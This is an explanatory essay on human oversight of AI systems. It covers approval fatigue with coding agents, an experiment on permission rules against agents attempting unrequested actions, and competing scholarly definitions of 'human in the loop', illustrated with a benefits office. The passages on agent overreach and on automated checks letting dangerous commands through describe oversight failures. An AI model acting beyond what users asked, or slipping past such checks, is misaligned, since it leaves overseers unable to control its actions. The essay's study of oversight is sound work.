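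In August, Anthropic made its automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. These users are no longer in the loop for most actions unless they change the setting. In the tester experiment, the check let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, which a programmer in ordinary use wouldn't be prompted about. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

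People can also set limits in advance, as half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people with no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, seven of them beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action separately. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

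The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of unwanted activity blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. Users had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group. The experiment provides little evidence about firm limits because few people set any. It also doesn't contradict the model of a tiring reviewer, because 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

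Mitchell and colleagues put more weight on keeping reviewers alert. They propose deliberate pauses in which reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" Employers could require breaks, divide long tasks into shifts, and rotate people between work with and without AI so that they keep their skills. They could also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Breaks and rotation have the advantage of not relying on reviewers to notice when they are tired.

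These measures have costs, some of which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Recording how fast someone approves requests is workplace surveillance, and users may dislike systems that make them think harder. Critics might also say that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users evaluate a search engine's results but have to authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The reply is reasonable, but it is also an argument against pausing at every step, since faster agents leave less time for each pause.

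Pauses are more practical at a few chosen points. One is when the agent proposes a plan. Users already reject plans far more often than individual actions, though the agent may not follow a plan they approve. Wu and colleagues suggest confirming the goal before work starts and saving checkpoints so that users can undo mistakes they didn't catch beforehand. Approval would still be needed for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email to a customer. At Anthropic's request, Claude estimated that 0.8 per cent of actions were irreversible in a sample of nearly a million by agents built on the company's models. At that rate, a task of 2,000 actions would produce 16 prompts, provided the system recognised every irreversible action. The programmer could review each in a minute and finish in about a quarter of an hour.

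## Proposals to define the phrase or drop it

Labelling scans and approving an AI agent's commands are very different jobs, but a person doing either can be called a human in the loop. Several scholars have defined the phrase more narrowly or listed the jobs it covers, and some would rather stop using it. To compare their proposals, suppose a benefits office uses a model to assess claims for help with rent. The model suggests refusing a claim, and the refusal can't take effect until a caseworker signs it.

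### Involvement in a particular decision

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price use the phrase for anyone who takes part in a specific decision made with the help of an algorithm. The definition doesn't require the person to be effective, so a caseworker who signs off on a decision without opening the file still qualifies. Crootof and colleagues deliberately left out that requirement because they were studying existing laws, which often put people into automated processes without making sure those people can do the job.

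*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) gave an earlier, stricter definition. It required the person to have "some degree of meaningful influence" over particular cases, and gave granting or denying benefits as an example. On that definition, a caseworker who signs everything only appears to be in the loop. The applicant can't tell this from the decision letter, so she may not know what she could contest. Voters who think people are making the refusals can't decide whether they accept automated ones.

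Crootof and colleagues call their own definition misleading. It leaves out whoever chose the past claims that trained the benefits model, whoever set the score at which it suggests a refusal, and whoever decided to buy it, though each of these people may affect thousands of claims. In a footnote, they point out that the GDPR does the same. They read Article 22 as concerned with a person involved when the algorithm is in use, "as opposed to when it is designed or trained". On this reading, the office couldn't satisfy the article by showing that hundreds of people had labelled the training data.

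Whether a human is in the loop also depends on where the decision begins and ends. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift. If its task is to move up and down on request, no human has been in the loop since lift operators disappeared, but if the task includes choosing a floor, every passenger is in the loop. Similarly, the caseworker is in the loop if the decision is the signed refusal, but nobody is if the decision is the model's score. The Court of Justice faced much the same choice in the SCHUFA case.

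If the definition included everyone who shapes the system, every automated system would have humans in the loop and the phrase would distinguish nothing. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues exclude coding, product design and the labelling of training data because they want to study how a person's involvement affects a particular applicant. That limit is sensible for their purpose, but it excludes the radiologist, whose job fits the phrase at least as well.

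### The MABA-MABA trap

Engineers have long listed what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at", as in the table in Bekey's 1969 survey. Crootof and colleagues use the initials of these phrases to name the MABA-MABA trap, the mistake lawmakers make with such lists when they assume that adding a person to a machine will combine the strengths of both.

The list might be accurate for the benefits office. The model applies the same rules to 10,000 claims without fatigue, and the caseworker understands that an applicant with no recent payslips may have been in hospital. But if she sees only a score and has three minutes, she can't use that understanding, so her review slows the process without adding her judgement.

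In a more dangerous example, US safety regulators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. A person may well be better than software at dealing with strange debris on a road, but not with less than a second to react.

Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, had made a similar argument from five areas of law, including railway safety and automated phone calls. Lawmakers tried to protect a value just by adding a person or removing one, and often left it less protected than before. She doesn't conclude that people and machines work badly together. In 2005, two amateur chess players working with computers won an online tournament against teams of grandmasters and a supercomputer. The amateurs knew less about chess but were better at working with their machines.

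A human reviewer can help even when the process is poorly designed, as a benefits system in Michigan shows. The state's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. It sent them questionnaires, often to mailboxes they didn't check, and if they didn't reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 per cent of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

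These figures don't come from a controlled comparison, and the reviewed cases may have differed from the others. If the reviewers did cause the improvement, it was partly because the program was so bad that almost any correction would help. A process that wrongly accuses 44 people out of every 100 still needs a better program, even if a person signs off on each accusation.

### Nine possible roles

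Crootof and colleagues advise lawmakers to say what the person is for, and describe nine roles that a human in the loop might have. For the caseworker, they would mean roughly this:

| Role | Why the office wants her signature | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To catch errors and bias, and allow for unusual circumstances | The file, enough time and power to change the result |
| Resilience | To limit the damage if the model breaks down | A way to stop the model or work without it |
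| Justificatory | To give the applicant reasons | An understanding of how the model reached its suggestion |
| Dignitary | To treat the applicant as a person | A chance to consider her circumstances |
| Accountability | To have somebody answer for the refusal | Enough control to deserve the blame |
| Stand-in | To show that the office has done something about automation | Very little beyond being there |
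| Friction | To slow refusals down | A step that the model can't skip |
| Warm body | To keep her in work | A job |
| Interface | To help the applicant deal with the system | Knowledge of the system and contact with the applicant |

The office can't tell whether the caseworker is succeeding until it decides which of these roles she has. If she is there to correct errors, the office should count the wrongful refusals she prevents. If she is there to give reasons, she needs to understand the model's suggestion but may not need the power to change it. One person can have several roles, and they may conflict. Spending longer on each claim might help her correct mistakes, but tenants would wait longer for their rent money.

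People may also disguise one role as another. A profession that wants to protect its jobs will find it easier to talk about preventing errors. If the aim is to prevent errors, a better model might help applicants more than keeping the caseworker would. Crootof and colleagues don't object to protecting jobs, but they want that reason stated openly so that people can debate the drawbacks.

They suggest that regulators could apply lighter scrutiny to organisations that state the human's role and defend it well, and penalise those that refuse to state it or misdescribe it. But organisations are least likely to put their worst motives in writing. As Crootof and colleagues expect, no benefits office will announce that its caseworker is there to take the blame.

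Naming a role also doesn't show that a person can fill it. In a 2021 study, people considered legal decisions less legitimate as AI became more involved, which supports the justificatory role. But whether the data had been gathered for that decision or came from a third party mattered far more. An office that wants applicants to trust its refusals might achieve more by changing where it gets its data than by having a person sign each refusal.

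### When the person takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure over which she had limited control, but this protects the system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, and the operators relied on a misleading indicator. They thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed the accident "Primarily on Human Error". The operators had made the accident worse, as Elish accepts, but so had the people who designed the controls and the managers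 who ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. According to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025), the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but misclassified her, and it warned the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at her phone, which makes her a less sympathetic example than the plant operators. But she was the one who faced the legal consequences, even though Uber had designed a job that required constant attention and gave her almost nothing to do.

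If a tenant loses her home after a wrongful refusal, the benefits office can point to the caseworker's signature. Whether this is unfair depends on what the caseworker could have done. Crootof and colleagues accept that a person may deserve the blame if she has the power, information, judgement and time to decide. A caseworker who has the full file and an hour to read it has little reason to object to being blamed if she signs without looking. But if she gets only a score and has forty more claims to sign before lunch, she is a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a decision she had little chance to check.

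Elish's concept gives a reason to be suspicious when an organisation is keen to say that somebody is in the loop, but it doesn't determine who is.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the image of a person in or on a loop with a question about cause and effect. Their definitions amount to the following:

- A person is **in the loop** if the process can't produce a decision without her contribution.
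- A person is **on the loop** if the process produces decisions by default, but she can intervene to prevent, change or override a decision, or change the process itself.

They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. The difference shows when the caseworker goes on holiday. She is a gate if suggested refusals wait for her return, and a switch if they take effect after five days unless she objects. The ten-level scale of automation has the same break between levels five and six, but there it is just one more step towards automation.

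Requiring a caseworker to sign every refusal makes her a necessary cause of it, but doesn't make her an overseer. Baum and Laux say an overseer must be systematically prepared, and able to monitor the system consciously and intervene when necessary, in order to reduce its risks substantially. A caseworker can sign 200 refusals a day without thinking about them or meeting any of these conditions.

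They also claim that oversight is always an on-the-loop role, because an overseer stands outside the process she watches. The caseworker has both roles if she signs refusals and also watches for signs that the model is going wrong. She is then partly checking a process she helps to run, which may make her less critical of it. Baum and Laux suggest that somebody independent review the overall pattern of decisions, or that the system show her where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

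This claim is less convincing than the definitions. If a well-trained caseworker studies each file and refuses to sign bad refusals, her signature is what protects applicants. Baum and Laux could reply that she is acting in her second role, but that seems an artificial way to describe one careful decision. Article 14 of the AI Act also includes a gate as a form of human oversight, since it requires two people to confirm certain biometric matches. This doesn't contradict Baum and Laux, who say they aren't trying to explain the Act's terms, but it limits how much their vocabulary helps someone reading the law.

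Baum and Laux are clearer than most about timing. A caseworker who can object before a refusal takes effect can still help that applicant, while a manager who reads last month's refusals and adjusts the model can help only future applicants. An official can also set limits in advance, such as forbidding the model to suggest a refusal when documents are missing. Baum and Laux count all three as on the loop, but the third only if the official can revise the limits in the light of experience. Otherwise, setting the limits is part of designing the system.

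The definitions still depend on what counts as the process. Suppose the model grants claims automatically but needs the caseworker's signature to refuse one. For claims as a whole, she isn't a gate, because grants don't need her signature, but she is more than a switch, because refusals need it. The solution is to treat refusals as a separate process, in which she is a gate again. Baum and Laux treat a driverless car the same way when it needs permission to change lanes but chooses its own route.

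Their definitions also cover only systems in use. They cite the labeller in active learning as an example of the confusion but don't give that role a new name.

### The person as an oracle

Chiodo and colleagues take their model from computability theory, the mathematics of what computers can calculate. In that theory, an oracle is something outside a program that answers the program's queries, and the program uses the answers without access to how the oracle reached them. Settles also called a labeller an oracle, but Chiodo and colleagues exclude training and study people who answer while a system is in use. In their model, the human oracle's answers don't have to be right or even consistent.

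They ask whether the person's answers can change the result, apart from stopping the system altogether. Write x for the claim, m for a calculation by the machine and h for the human's answer. Their three types are then:

Trivial monitoring: result = m(x), or no result

Endpoint action: result = h(m(x))

Involved interaction: a₁ = h(m₁(x)), a₂ = h(m₂(x, a₁)), and so on, with result = m(x, a₁, a₂, …)

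Their example is a route planner. In trivial monitoring, it offers the driver one route to accept or reject. In endpoint action, it offers several and the driver picks one. In involved interaction, the driver might start by saying she wants to visit her sibling. The planner asks when she is going and uses the answer to choose its next question. It might end by suggesting that she take the train.

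The caseworker is a trivial monitor if she can only sign the refusal or leave it unsigned, because the applicant gets no money either way. If she can grant the claim instead, her role becomes endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the system might prompt her to say whether a gap in the applicant's income is due to illness, then use her answer to determine what other information to collect.

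Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction because it gives the person more influence and more chances to notice a problem. But the mathematics doesn't measure how hard the work is. Twenty yes-or-no questions, fixed in advance, carry the same information as a single choice from a list of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) options. A caseworker could manage the questions but not the list, as Chiodo and colleagues recognise. The type of arrangement also doesn't show whether the caseworker is tired, untrained or afraid of her manager, so they separately list ways human involvement can fail.

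The definitions give different answers even for simple arrangements:

| Arrangement | Crootof and colleagues | Brennan-Marquez and colleagues | Baum and Laux | Chiodo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She can only sign or not sign, and always signs | In the loop | Not in the loop | In the loop | Trivial monitoring |
| She reads the file and must grant or refuse the claim | In the loop | In the loop | In the loop | Endpoint action |
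| The refusal takes effect after five days unless she grants the claim, which she sometimes does | In the loop | In the loop | On the loop | Endpoint action |

The sharpest disagreement is about a caseworker who can only sign or not sign. Baum and Laux classify her as in the loop because nothing happens without her. Chiodo and colleagues compare such trivial monitoring to being on the loop, because she can stop the process but can't influence its output.

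### Responsibility against explainability

Chiodo and colleagues also argue that arrangements which are easier to explain make responsibility harder to assign, a trade-off they call "unavoidable". If the caseworker only signs at the end, her contribution is clear, but the model's work remains a black box. If the system asks for her input ten times, its questions reveal something about how it is reaching a decision. But each answer affects the next question, so it is harder to tell whether she or the model caused a wrongful refusal.

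The tension is plausible, though not a proven theorem, and good records could reduce it but not eliminate it. If the caseworker gave one wrong answer, the office could run the model again with the right one and see whether the refusal disappears. This works well when the remaining questions stay the same. When the corrected answer leads to new questions, somebody has to guess how she would have answered them.

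Responsibility can also be clearly assigned to the wrong person. The caseworker who signs at the end is easy to identify, so she can end up taking the blame for the people who chose the model and set her workload.

Chiodo and colleagues draw on British asbestos lawsuits to address cases where nobody can separate the contributions. Some workers developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos fibres, and doctors couldn't establish whose fibres had caused it. The courts held employers liable for materially increasing the risk, sometimes in proportion to the length of exposure. By analogy, a court might divide the cost of a wrongful refusal between the benefits office and the company that supplied the model. The shares would be harder to work out, though, because bad training data and an excessive workload have no common measure like years of exposure.

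### Humanwashing

Ben Wilson and three colleagues argue in *Humanwashing* that the problem is the word "loop". A loop needs a path that returns to where it began. In Sheridan's remotely operated vehicle, information travelled from the sensors to the controller and instructions travelled back. In a typical decision system, information comes in from many sources and a decision goes out, but nothing routinely returns. The benefits office sends its refusal to the applicant, but no information about what happens to her goes back to the model.

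Wilson and colleagues find a real loop in interactive machine learning, where people's corrections change the model. But that loop was designed to improve the model, not for oversight. They think organisations use its reassuring name for arrangements in which a person may have no effect, and call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. Everyday English adds to the confusion, since keeping a colleague "in the loop" usually means telling her what is happening without expecting her to act.

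They advise readers to ask whether the phrase refers to training or to decisions. If it refers to decisions, readers should also ask what the person is supposed to change and what evidence shows that she does. The benefits office could answer by publishing how many suggested refusals its caseworkers overturn and how many of those reversals turn out to be right. If the office can show only that a caseworker signed each decision, the charge of humanwashing looks fair.

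Their division between learning systems and deployed ones is too neat, however. They write that interactive learning systems are nowhere near being used where the consequences are serious. Continuous active learning is an exception, because lawyers reviewing documents for a lawsuit decide what happens to each document while their labels retrain the software. The benefits office would also create a loop if it trained its next model on the caseworker's decisions, though the new model could repeat her mistakes. Training a model on the loan officer's decisions would carry the same risk.

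*Humanwashing* is an argument about language and doesn't measure how often organisations use the phrase to mislead. Wilson and colleagues propose using surveys and workplace observation to find out what people in the loop actually do.

### The case for keeping the phrase

The best reason to keep "human in the loop" is that most people who work with AI already roughly know what it means. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents "in", "on" and "over" the loop as the taxonomy "the field uses". A person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. A benefits office could use all three, with caseworkers approving refusals, a supervisor watching for sudden changes and senior officials reviewing the yearly figures.

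Replacing the phrase wouldn't prevent humanwashing, because any term that reassures people will attract organisations that want to use it without doing what it describes. The AI Act uses "human oversight", which a company can claim to have just as easily. People who use "meaningful human control" disagree about what counts as meaningful.

Other researchers can also adopt a precise definition. Faas and colleagues used Baum and Laux's distinction in their study of the university tutors, who could correct the learning assistant but didn't have to approve its answers before students received them. The distinction made clear that reviewing conversations afterwards was different work from approving each answer.

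Despite that adoption, writers still define the terms differently. Mitchell and colleagues define human-in-the-loop broadly enough to include both making decisions and labelling data. *Metis AI* (2026) calls the human in the loop "supervisory", because AI makes a recommendation and a person reviews it. It reserves "constitutive" for a "human in the lead", who does the task with AI's support. Baum and Laux use "constitutive" for the human in the loop, so the caseworker who must sign is constitutive in their terms but supervisory in the other paper's. "Over the loop" has also changed meaning since Singapore's 2019 framework, where it meant adjusting a system while it ran.

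A writer can keep the phrase as a general label but must define it whenever something depends on its meaning. The benefits office might state that a caseworker decides every suggested refusal before it takes effect, sees the whole file, can grant the claim herself and handles no more than thirty claims a day. An applicant or an inspector could check each part of that statement, whether or not the office also calls the caseworker a human in the loop.
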